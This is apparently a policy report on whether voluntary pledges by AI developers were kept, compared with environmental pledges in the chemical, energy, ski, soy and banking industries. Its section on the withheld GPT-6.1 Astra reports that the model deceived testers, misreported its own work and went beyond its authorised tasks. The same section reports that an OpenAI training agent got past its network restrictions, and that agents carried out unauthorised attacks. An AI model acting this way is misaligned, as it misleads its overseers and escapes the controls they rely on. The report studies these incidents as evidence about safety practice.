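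A watermark inside the image itself is harder to remove. Google uses one called SynthID, which it has extended from images and audio to text and video. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers twice a year, credited Google DeepMind with strong watermark protection. At least one company therefore had more than a token system three years after the pledge.

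### Keeping abuse out of training data

The child-safety principles of April 2024 include more promises about design. Polgar (2024) names ten original signers in *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies*, and an eleventh, Invoke, joined later. The signers promised to keep child sexual abuse material out of their training data, test their models for the ability to produce it, and mark what their models generate. They also promised to publish their progress, which the White House commitments had not required.

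Three smaller companies reported about every three months. The other eight, including all the largest, chose to report once a year, and their first report appeared in October 2025, 18 months after the pledge. Portnoff and Simpson (2025) assembled that report, *Safety by Design*, for Thorn. Companies could answer a survey, link to something they had already published, or both. Portnoff and Simpson listed what a company had not yet done only if the company agreed to that analysis, and Thorn did not audit any of the answers.

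The answers about training data vary a good deal:

| Company | What it reported about its training data |
|---|---|
| Google | It filters at several stages, and in 2025 it found abuse material in datasets before training and reported it to the authorities' clearing house |
| Meta | It filters all data used in research, except data that people have fully reviewed or that comes from platforms with standard protections |
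| Anthropic | It was still setting up a system to compare its data with lists of known abuse images, but had released no model that generates images |
| Mistral AI | It had checked 100% of its data, but would not say how well its filters work |
| Metaphysic | It had checked 100% of its data, which comes from film studios, and found no abuse material |

Google's answer is the best evidence that a signer's filters kept harmful images out of a model, although Google might have used the same filters without the pledge. Mistral's answer shows that a developer can keep a promise about its own data without covering its whole product. Mistral's users can generate images, but the model comes from another developer, Black Forest Labs, which is not among the 11 companies in the annual report.

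Even a model trained on data free of child abuse images may be able to produce them by combining what it learned from innocent pictures of children and from adult sexual images. The signers promised to address this risk. Metaphysic reports that it separates the two kinds of material, though its tools for estimating age perform worse than those for recognising sexual content. Thorn says that more companies need a strategy for this. It also warns that ordinary filters for adult content can miss signs of child abuse, and recommends specialised tools. Thorn supplies such tools, so it has an interest in the recommendation.

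Thorn reports that companies detected and blocked hundreds of thousands of attempts to generate harmful content. If the companies' figures are right, that is a real result, but we don't know how many attempts succeeded, so we can't tell whether the safeguards stopped 99% of them or 50%.

The pledge also doesn't bind developers who never signed it, such as xAI. The Future of Life Institute gave xAI a failing grade for current harms, and the institute's reviewers cited reports that people had used the company's chatbot, Grok, to produce child abuse imagery on a large scale and to undress people in photographs. This doesn't prove that the pledge would have prevented the abuse, since companies willing to sign may already be more careful.

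### The promise to protect elections

At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, 27 companies signed an accord about deceptive AI content in that year's elections. They included developers such as Google and OpenAI, social networks such as TikTok, and the chip designer Arm. Some of their eight commitments were about design, such as building tools to mark AI-generated content, and others were about public education or cooperation.

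The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reviewed the results a year later. The center, a policy institute at New York University, looked at three occasions when companies could report their progress: a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, an update on the accord's website in September, and the center's own request in December. About 85% of the companies gave Warner some information, but fewer than half used either of the other two. Those that did report covered an average of 66.4% of the eight commitments.

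The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) rated each commitment as met, partly met or not met, and accepted the companies' claims without checking them. Of the "not met" ratings, 65.5% were given because a company sent no report, and the other 34.5% because its report left out the commitment. Anthropic, for example, told Senator Mark Warner about seven of its commitments but not about educating the public. Google's work on public education was rated "partly met" based on a general sentence on the accord's website about supporting media literacy, but "met" based on the specific measures it described to Warner, such as €25 million for educational programmes.

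The ratings therefore depend heavily on how well a company describes its work. The center also published the companies' replies to its own request. Amazon (2025) described the watermarks in its image and video generators but did not mention elections. Google was more specific, replying that it had restricted the kinds of election questions its chatbot Gemini would answer. That design is beneficial, but it puts Google at a disadvantage because some people will ask a rival chatbot the questions Gemini refuses.

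The Brennan Center notes that there is no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation changed the result of any major election in 2024. This doesn't show that the accord worked, because people who wanted to deceive voters could use tools from companies that hadn't signed it, and their attempts might have had little effect even without the accord.

### The safety frameworks promised at Seoul

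Sixteen developers made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, they promised to publish safety frameworks that set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The frameworks were due by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

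This deadline makes part of the pledge unusually easy to check. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when the Seoul summit opened, and the South Korean company Naver published one that summer. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025. So ten of the original 16 signers published a framework on time, six of them just before the deadline. That timing suggests that the pledge caused some companies to write a framework, or at least to finish one.

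The other six published no full framework by the deadline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from early 2025, includes Inflection, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI among those that had published nothing. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. xAI met the deadline only with a draft. It promised a revised version within three months but took about six.

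The Midas Project (2025) judged the companies more strictly, by whether they had fulfilled every part of the promise, and concluded that ten of the 16 had not. Meta and xAI were among the ten, although both had published something. Anthropic received the best grade, a B−, and six companies received an F.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted 12 companies with published policies, including some that had joined the commitments after the summit. But the Future of Life Institute found that two signers, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had no framework as of June 2026, 16 months after the deadline.

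### What the frameworks contain

A company can publish a framework on time and promise very little in it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

Stelling and colleagues suggest that low scores may be natural in a young field. But they also calculated that a company that copied the best practice already found in any of the 12 frameworks on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest for governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, which firms in other industries have done for decades.

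Most frameworks also let companies decide later whether to act, using phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including a pause in development. A developer can hardly break a promise to consider something, so a company with a vague framework can have a perfect record of keeping it. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, because their thresholds often depended on terms too vague to measure, such as "severe".

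Stelling and colleagues scored the companies' written promises, and they warn that these may not match what the companies do. A developer might be more careful than a thin framework requires, or might ignore a detailed one.

The Future of Life Institute tried to judge developers' practices as well. For its July 2026 index, seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, including test results, harm from their products and protection for whistleblowers. On a scale where 4.0 is an A, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. The other five scored below 1, and three of them (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) failed.

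The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, so it is not a neutral examiner. One of its indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Two indicators out of 37 probably explain little of the gap between the best and worst developers, but they could affect a close ranking.

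The more important finding for the Seoul promise is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic did so in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. One reviewer said Google DeepMind had effectively voided its framework's earlier pause commitments.

These changes are hard to reconcile with the developers' promise at Seoul to stop if they could not keep a model's risks below the thresholds. But each developer sets its own thresholds and decides whether its safeguards are good enough, so a company can weaken its framework and still claim never to have crossed an intolerable level of risk. Developers have kept the promise to publish a document better than the promise to stop, which would require a far greater sacrifice.

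### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI made one of the few AI pledges with a number in it. It announced a team called Superalignment, which aimed to work out within four years how to control AI much more intelligent than people, and said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over that period. Compute, the processing power of specialised chips, was what every team at OpenAI needed most.

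The promise was less exact than it looked, because OpenAI did not publish how much compute it had secured or when researchers would get their share. Suppose it had secured 100 units by July 2023. It would have owed the project 20 units, but it could have supplied five each year or nearly all of them in the last year. If OpenAI's total later grew to 1,000 units, those 20 units would be only 2% of it.

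In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for more compute. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Both men resigned that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it.

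OpenAI responded that it had moved the team's work into other research groups. That summer, in a letter to US senators, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the company had committed at least 20% of its computing resources to safety over several years. He said OpenAI had always meant this for safety work across the company, not for one team. In the original announcement, OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute, which partly supports his account.

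But OpenAI also named a specific problem in the announcement, the control of superintelligent AI. Company-wide safety work can include other tasks, such as filtering a chatbot's answers, which OpenAI would have to do for its customers anyway. Kwon's version of the pledge is therefore easier to meet, even if it refers to a share of all the company's computing power.

OpenAI has not published the figures needed to test either version of the promise, though publishing one percentage a year would have settled the question. Based on the testimony, the company probably broke the promise as its own researchers understood it.

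### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google and British politicians disagreed about what counted as a "release". In the White House commitments, Google had promised to publish reports on significant new models, including the results of safety tests. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025, calling it an experimental version, but published no such report at the time. It followed with a six-page summary on 16 April and more detail on 28 April.

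In August, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. The signers included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a campaigner for children's rights online. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the outside bodies that test its models.

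Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments. It had said in the spring that it tested the model before letting people use it and would publish the report when the model left its experimental stage. Gemini 2.5 Pro left that stage in June, so the report was about two months early by Google's definition but at least three weeks late by the parliamentarians' definition.

Neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments set a deadline in days, so the texts do not settle the matter. Still, the critics' position better fits the purpose of a safety report. Google had opened the model to users of its free chatbot within days, and calling it "experimental" did not change the risks to them. If a company may wait until it drops that label, it can postpone the report for as long as it likes.

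Google also told TIME that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model but received it only after the March release. The Seoul text asks companies to explain how they involve outsiders in assessing risks, but does not require them to involve a government before release. So Google may have kept its literal promise here too, while the public got less protection than many people would expect from it.

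In this case, the report was late, but no harm was proven. Outsiders can easily detect a delay by comparing two publication dates, but nobody could have checked how much compute OpenAI gave its safety team in the same way.

### The model that OpenAI withheld

Developers have also given up products for safety reasons. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests, and in some did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

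Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model was better than its predecessor at avoiding "model laziness", in which a model stops before finishing a task. Customers care about this, but the same persistence may have made the model carry on without permission. OpenAI plans to find out what caused the problem and to keep working on the underlying model, so it may recover part of its investment later.

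OpenAI gave up an early launch of a more capable product, which fits its stated policy of holding models to a high safety standard before release. But Jain referred only to a general bar, and OpenAI did not publicly cite a written rule that required the decision. The decision is therefore good evidence that the company will sometimes make sacrifices for safety, but weaker evidence that a pledge required it to.

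OpenAI had commercial reasons as well. Businesses won't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, and a serious accident would have been especially damaging after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Outsiders have only the company's account of the tests, but that account is plausible because the UK's AI Security Institute had found a similar tendency in the preceding model, GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, that model was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

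Mint also describes a costly pause that month. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software alerted staff after 15 minutes, and they stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models until it had better safeguards. But this pause followed an accident, whereas OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer could use it.

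### The record so far

The table lists the main pledges and what outsiders have established about them. "Measurable" means that someone outside the company could check the pledge using information that is now public.

| Pledge | Date | Measurable? | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight White House commitments | July 2023 to July 2024 | Partly, because much of the wording is vague | Public evidence for about half of the items on average | Wang and colleagues |
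| White House promise to mark AI-generated audio and images | July 2023 to July 2024 | Mostly | About 84% among the eight companies with such models, with no test of whether marks survive | Wang and colleagues |
| White House promise to report on new models, as applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro | July 2023 | Yes, but with no deadline | First report 22 days after public access | TIME |
| OpenAI's 20% of computing power | July 2023 | No, because OpenAI published no figures | Probably broken as the team understood it, which OpenAI disputes | Fortune |
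| Election accord | February 2024 | Partly, with no agreed measures | Companies that reported covered two-thirds of the commitments on average | Brennan Center |
| Child-safety principles | April 2024 | Partly, from unaudited reports | Several companies report filtering their training data, and gaps remain | Portnoff and Simpson |
| Seoul promise to publish a safety framework | May 2024 | Yes | Ten of the 16 original signers on time, and at least two still without one in June 2026 | METR and the Future of Life Institute |
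| Seoul promise to stop if risks are intolerable | May 2024 | No, because each company sets its own thresholds | Four leading developers have weakened or dropped related pledges to pause | Future of Life Institute |
| OpenAI's safety bar for releases, as applied to GPT-6.1 Astra | Decision in September 2026 | No, because only OpenAI saw the tests | Planned October release withheld | Rai |

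## Did pledges on environmental conduct work in other industries?

Nobody can yet measure how much AI pledges changed developers' conduct, because most figures start after developers signed and leave out those that didn't sign. Pollution researchers have better data. Since 1987, American factories have had to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals every year to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whether or not they have pledged to reduce them. Economists can therefore follow both signers and non-signers from before a pledge until years afterwards.

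In most of these studies, companies that made a pledge cut their pollution no faster than similar companies that didn't, and in some they did worse. A pledge by soy traders in Brazil was far more successful, but it lost its main members once keeping it became expensive.

### How researchers isolate the effect of a pledge

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of EPA Voluntary Programs* (2014) lists several reasons from earlier research why companies join voluntary programmes, including saving money, impressing customers and investors, hiding a poor record and heading off regulation. Companies that join to show off their record probably polluted little beforehand, while those with something to hide probably polluted a lot. Comparing members with non-members can therefore make a pledge look more or less effective than it is. Researchers use several methods to deal with this selection effect.

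| Method | What researchers compare | What can mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | Members' pollution before and after they join | Pollution may be falling everywhere |
| Simple comparison | Members' pollution and non-members' pollution | Members may have been different from the start |
| Difference-in-differences | The change among members and the change among non-members | The two groups might have changed at different rates anyway |
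| Matching | Each member and a non-member with similar recorded traits | Nobody may have recorded the trait that matters, such as a manager's attitude |
| Instrumental variables | Companies that an outside circumstance made more likely to join and companies that it did not | The circumstance may affect pollution directly |

Industry associations tend to publish before-and-after figures. The American Chemistry Council announced that members of its Responsible Care programme had a third consecutive year of record employee safety, according to BIC Magazine's *Responsible Care companies deliver third consecutive year of record-low employee safety rate*. The programme might have caused the record, but it might also have happened because every chemical company was buying safer equipment.

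Suppose Dow Chemical has one plant in New Jersey, where local officials are pressing it to pollute less, and another in Louisiana, where they are not. The pressure in New Jersey makes Dow more likely to join a pledge, which would also make the Louisiana plant a member, for reasons unrelated to its own pollution. Researchers can use this pressure as an instrumental variable by comparing plants like the one in Louisiana with others whose sister plants face no pressure.

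Suppose 60% of plants with pressured sister plants belong to members, compared with 20% of other plants, and the first group pollutes 2% less on average. Only 40 in every 100 plants in the first group are members because of the pressure, so those 40 must account for the whole difference in pollution. The estimated effect of joining is therefore 2% divided by 0.4, or a 5% reduction. The estimate would be wrong if Dow developed a cleaner process in New Jersey and then installed it in Louisiana, because the effect of the new process would be counted as an effect of the pledge.

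### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Polls suggested that most people judged the companies together, which gave even careful firms a reason to improve the industry's reputation. In 1989 the industry's main American association, now the American Chemistry Council, created Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it.

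Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to run certain programmes but not to achieve particular results. One called for continuing reductions in waste, for example, but a company could meet it by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but had expelled none by 2000.

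King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested the programme with data on 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size and line of business.

The study found that larger and better-known companies were more likely to be members, probably because they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to be members. A heavy polluter can benefit from sharing a label with cleaner companies, especially if outsiders can't tell them apart.

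Before the programme, members and non-members reduced their emissions at similar rates. From 1990, non-members' annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so the programme would have looked successful to anyone who saw only that figure.

King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members more than members by drawing attention to companies that had not joined. If so, comparing the two groups understates the good it did. They were also cautious about claiming that it made members worse. When they controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap in relative improvement after 1990 was no longer statistically significant. That test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real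 effect.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used instrumental variables, including the characteristics of a company's other plants, in their working paper *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*. They studied 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that the effect of membership on a plant's toxic air pollution per employee was between a 2% reduction and a 12% increase. In the version published in 2013, which covered 3,278 plants, they estimated that members' plants emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants. The average plant was reducing its pollution by about 4% a year, so an increase of that size would cancel roughly four years of reductions.

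The estimates differ enough that the size of any harm is uncertain, but neither version shows an average reduction in pollution. In the working paper, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger could attribute a statistically significant reduction to the programme at only about 1% of members' plants. They had no direct figures for each plant's output, so they used its number of employees instead. This could make members look dirtier if they replaced workers with machines faster than other companies did, though the researchers also found no reduction with other measures.

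Responsible Care may have done better at preventing accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated with instrumental variables that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even the lower estimate would mean $180 million a year in avoided losses.

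Another result makes the higher estimate harder to believe. The estimated reduction in accidents that involved production processes or breaches of the programme's codes was 5.75 per 100 plants, nearly twice the reduction for accidents of all kinds. Both can be true of the same plants only if other accidents increased. Still, it makes sense that a pledge would do more to prevent accidents than pollution. An explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its staff, so managers have a reason to use what they learn from other members, whereas much of the harm from routine pollution falls on people outside the company.

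The programme failed on pollution because it attracted dirty companies, nobody outside checked what they did, and the association did not punish them, partly because competition law limits the penalties that rivals can impose on one another. King and Lenox contrast this with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own safety body, which twice gave its assessment of a member to the government regulator. In one case, the regulator ordered a shutdown.

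### What changed when outsiders had to certify members

The chemical association later tried to fix the lack of checks by requiring audits. It announced the reform in 2002, and by the end of 2007 every member had to pass an audit by an independent, accredited firm. Andrew King says in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox directly helped to improve the programme. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) adds that government rules covered 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988.

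The audits do not seem to have reduced pollution. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. They compared how emissions changed at members' plants and at other chemical plants after certification became compulsory in 2005, and found no detectable effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, used the same approach at 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

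The most likely reason is that the auditors checked management systems rather than emissions. A company had to show that it had environmental goals and procedures for pursuing them, but it chose those goals itself. It could therefore pass an honest audit with modest goals and a well-run system. This is the means–ends decoupling that Bromley and Powell described, in which an organisation carries out a policy that does little to achieve its intended purpose.

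But this kind of certification can help. Vidovic and colleagues cite two careful studies of ISO 14001, the international standard on which the chemical association modelled its certification. In both, certified plants cut pollution more than uncertified ones. Companies choose whether to seek ISO 14001 certification, whereas the association required audits of every member, including those that wanted only the label.

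### The 33/50 Program

The EPA's 33/50 Program, launched in 1991, had the clear target that Responsible Care lacked. The agency asked companies to help cut national releases of 17 highly toxic chemicals to 33% below 1988 levels by 1992 and 50% below by 1995. It encouraged them to find less toxic substitutes, reformulate products and redesign production, according to Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*. This emphasis on redesign made it closer to a design pledge than most environmental programmes are.

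*Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) describes the EPA's voluntary program for reducing pollution. The agency eventually invited about 8,100 companies, and the roughly 1,300 that joined had produced more than 60% of the 1988 releases. The EPA set no targets for individual companies and did not penalize those that refused to join or dropped out. It offered members publicity, certificates and a chance to exchange technical information.

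According to the EPA, the country reached the 50% goal in 1994, a year early. That doesn't show that the pledge worked, because the goal counted reductions by companies that never joined and any reductions made between 1988 and 1991, before the programme existed.

Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, ran a better test on chemical companies. After correcting for which companies chose to join, they found that participation led to a statistically significant fall in toxic releases between 1991 and 1993. Participation also lowered companies' current return on investment but raised their expected long-run profits. Companies might therefore have made the cuts partly for their own benefit, even without a penalty.

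Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna (not the Khanna of the 1999 study) reached a different result in 2007. According to Innes and Sam's *Voluntary Pollution Reductions* (2008), Vidovic and Khanna argued that the effect disappears once researchers account for changes over time, such as a new law or a cheaper process that reduces releases everywhere.

In their later study, Vidovic and Khanna examined 2,034 facilities belonging to 197 participating companies, and compared those that had made their own commitment with those that had not. A company counted as a participant even if only one of its facilities took part, so the others could share the good publicity without doing anything. The more polluting facilities were more likely to commit, but committing was not associated with a fall in releases.

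This comparison would miss a company-wide effect. If a chief executive signed the pledge and then ordered every factory to reduce its releases, committed and uncommitted factories would improve together. Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, also used facility data but included factories whose parent companies had not joined, and found that participation reduced releases. Their approach can detect a company-wide effect, but the result could also reflect other differences between companies that join and companies that don't.

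The evidence on 33/50 is therefore divided. The programme set no targets for individual companies and had no penalty for those that joined and then did not cut their releases. If it failed, a lack of measurement was not the reason, because the law already required factories to report their releases.

### Early and late joiners in the electricity industry

In the mid-1990s the US Department of Energy and the electricity industry set up the Climate Challenge, a programme to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. Each company agreed its own goals with the department and faced no penalty for missing them. Magali Delmas and Maria Montes-Sancho (2010) studied the programme up to its end in 2000 and found that, on average, participants reduced their emissions no more than non-participants did.

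The average hid a difference between companies that joined early and those that joined late. Early joiners were under more political pressure in their home states and made larger reductions. Late joiners mostly cooperated in name only. Other companies' efforts had already given the programme a good reputation, which late joiners could share just by signing.

Suppose, for example, that 50 early joiners each cut emissions by 6%, 50 late joiners cut nothing, and non-participants cut 3%. The participants' average is also 3%, so the programme seems to have had no effect, even though half its members cut twice as much as non-participants. However, the early joiners might have made these cuts without the pledge, because their states were already pressing them to.

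The programme failed because later members made little effort and nothing required them to do more. A programme can partly avoid this by making entry harder as its reputation grows, for example by requiring new members to show a reduction before they may use its name.

### Sustainable Slopes

American ski resorts launched a programme called Sustainable Slopes in 2000. Their trade association wrote the principles, which covered topics such as water, energy, waste and wildlife, and several government agencies supported them. Resorts did not have to meet a specific standard or allow outside inspections, and they did not risk expulsion for a poor record.

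Jorge Rivera and Peter de Leon (2004) compared participating and non-participating resorts in the western United States. They measured performance with a scorecard that environmental groups published, and corrected statistically for the kinds of resort that joined. Resorts under more pressure from federal and state authorities were more likely to take part, but participants had lower environmental scores than non-participants.

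Groups with strong views of their own produced the scorecard, and they gave a lot of weight to whether a resort expanded into undeveloped land, so a resort that saved energy but built new runs could score poorly. The resorts also had little time to change anything before Rivera and de Leon measured them, so the result is better evidence about which resorts joined than about how the programme affected them.

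In 2006, Rivera, de Leon and Charles Koerber examined the programme again after five years. Participants now did better at conserving natural resources such as energy and water, but no better overall or at managing expansion, pollution or wildlife habitat. Saving energy and water also lowers a resort's bills, while leaving a mountainside undeveloped means giving up revenue. The resorts apparently did more where keeping the pledge cost them less, and they could ignore the expensive parts without facing an inspection or a penalty.

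In a 2008 meta-analysis of studies of voluntary environmental programmes, Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides found that non-participants had improved their environmental performance by 7.7% more than participants. The results were especially poor for programmes in which members monitored themselves. The pooled figure has the same weaknesses as the underlying studies, including any failure to correct for which companies chose to join, so it does not show that signing a pledge makes a company pollute more. But it is some evidence that the poor results of Responsible Care and Sustainable Slopes were not isolated cases.

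### The Amazon soy moratorium

In 2006 the campaign group Greenpeace published an investigation that linked soy grown on cleared Amazon forest to chicken sold by McDonald's in Europe. McDonald's and other food companies pressed their suppliers to act. That July, the main soy traders in Brazil, including Cargill and Bunge, promised not to buy soy from Amazon land cleared after that month. They later moved the cut-off date to 2008.

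Farmers, not the companies that made this promise, cleared the forest. Traders could buy soy from land that farmers had cleared long before, so the moratorium cost them fairly little. The signers bought around 90% of the soy grown in the Amazon, so a farmer who broke the rule could lose most potential customers, even though no law imposed this penalty.

Breaches were also easy to see. A working group of traders, campaigners and, later, government bodies used satellite images to find soy on recently cleared land, so it didn't have to rely on reports from farmers or traders. The traders then stopped buying from the farms the group identified.

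Holly Gibbs and colleagues (2015) found that nearly 30% of soy expansion in the Amazon replaced forest in the two years before the moratorium. By 2014 the share was about 1%. Soy farming continued to grow quickly, but mostly on already cleared land, such as old cattle pasture.

This before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the effect of the soy moratorium, because Brazil's government was enforcing its forest laws more strictly in the same years. Farmers could also grow soy on old pasture while ranchers cleared new forest for the displaced cattle. Robert Heilmayr and colleagues (2020) addressed much of this by comparing forest clearing in three ways at once: before and after 2006, on land suitable and unsuitable for soy, and in the Amazon and the neighbouring Cerrado savanna, where the moratorium did not apply. This helps separate the moratorium's effect from other causes, since stricter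 policing across the Amazon should have affected both kinds of land there, and higher soy prices should have affected suitable land in both regions.

Heilmayr and colleagues estimated that the Amazon soy moratorium prevented about 18,000 square kilometres of deforestation in its first decade, an area nearly the size of Wales. The estimate could be off by 9,000 square kilometres in either direction, but even the low end is a substantial effect. If the moratorium pushed some soy farmers into the Cerrado, the estimate could exaggerate the benefit. The researchers also concluded that the soy traders had depended on public policies, including the government's satellite monitoring and its register of rural properties.

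The moratorium's success made it unpopular with farmers. Brazilian law lets landowners in the Amazon forest clear up to 20% of their property, but the traders refused even soy grown on this legally cleared land. Farmers argued that a group of foreign and Brazilian companies was overriding their legal rights. The objection is serious because the farmers had no vote on the rule and few other buyers.

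Their allies attacked the moratorium. In August 2025 Brazil's competition authority, CADE, ordered the traders to suspend it while the agency investigated them as a possible cartel. A court blocked the order, and CADE then postponed the order until January 2026. In November a Supreme Court judge halted the proceedings over the moratorium while the Supreme Court considered the wider dispute.

The state of Mato Grosso, Brazil's largest soy producer, had passed a law that removed tax benefits from companies in agreements stricter than national environmental law. The Supreme Court allowed that part of the law to take effect in January 2026. The same month, Abiove, which represents the largest traders, announced it was leaving the moratorium.

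The traders left because politicians had made the pledge more expensive to keep, not because dirty companies had joined or because nobody could detect or punish a breach. Until 2025, a trader that bought soy from newly cleared land risked losing European customers. By 2026, a trader that kept refusing such soy would lose tax benefits and might face a cartel case. Individual companies can still refuse it under their own policies, but a farmer who loses one buyer can sell to another.

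### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Politics also helped to end the largest joint climate pledge in finance. In April 2021, 43 banks founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance with support from the United Nations. Members promised to bring the emissions from the activities they finance to net zero by 2050, meaning that removals would balance any remaining emissions. They also had to set targets for 2030 or sooner and report on them every year. At its height, the alliance had more than 140 members, which held about 40% of the world's banking assets.

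The promise probably didn't change much lending even then. Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez (2024) studied bank loans in Europe using official credit records. Banks that made climate commitments did not cut credit to the high-emission sectors they had targeted any more than other banks did. Their borrowers were also no more likely to set climate targets of their own. Such loans can take years to be repaid, so a later study might have found a larger effect, but many banks left before anyone could carry one out.

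Republican politicians in the United States had been attacking the alliance since at least 2022, when 19 state attorneys general demanded documents from six large American banks about their membership. They argued that banks that jointly restricted loans to oil and gas companies could be breaking competition law. Some states also threatened to stop doing business with banks they accused of boycotting such companies.

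Goldman Sachs left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election. The other five large American banks had left by 7 January 2025, and Canada's largest banks followed that month. In April the remaining members dropped the requirement to align their targets with limiting global warming to 1.5°C, partly in the hope of keeping the group together. HSBC left in July and Barclays in August. Barclays said it left because most global banks had gone and the alliance no longer had the membership to support the bank's plans.

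By this explanation, a joint pledge can collapse as members leave. When most of its competitors are members, a bank that turns away an oil company can expect some of them to do the same. Each departure makes a competitor more likely to take the business and leaves fewer banks to share the political attacks. In October 2025 the remaining members voted to close the alliance, although its guidance on setting targets stayed available.

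The alliance required targets and reports, so its members could not be as vague as the ski resorts. But its strongest penalty was expulsion, which could not deter a bank that wanted to leave. Many banks said they would keep their own climate targets. Wells Fargo dropped its main ones within three months of leaving.

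## Did pledges to change product design work in other industries?

Companies in several other industries have promised to build their own products differently. These promises are much closer to an AI design pledge than those of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, whose members made promises about emissions that came mostly from their borrowers. Researchers can buy a car, a television box or a loaf of bread and test whether it matches the promise. The table lists six such pledges.

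| Who promised | What they promised | Deadline | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 carmakers in the United States, 2016 | Automatic emergency braking on at least 95% of new light vehicles | The production year from September 2022, and three years later for heavier models | A federal agency, an insurers' research institute and Consumer Reports, using the companies' own figures |
| European carmakers, 1998 | New cars that emit 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre on average | 2008 | The European Commission, every year |
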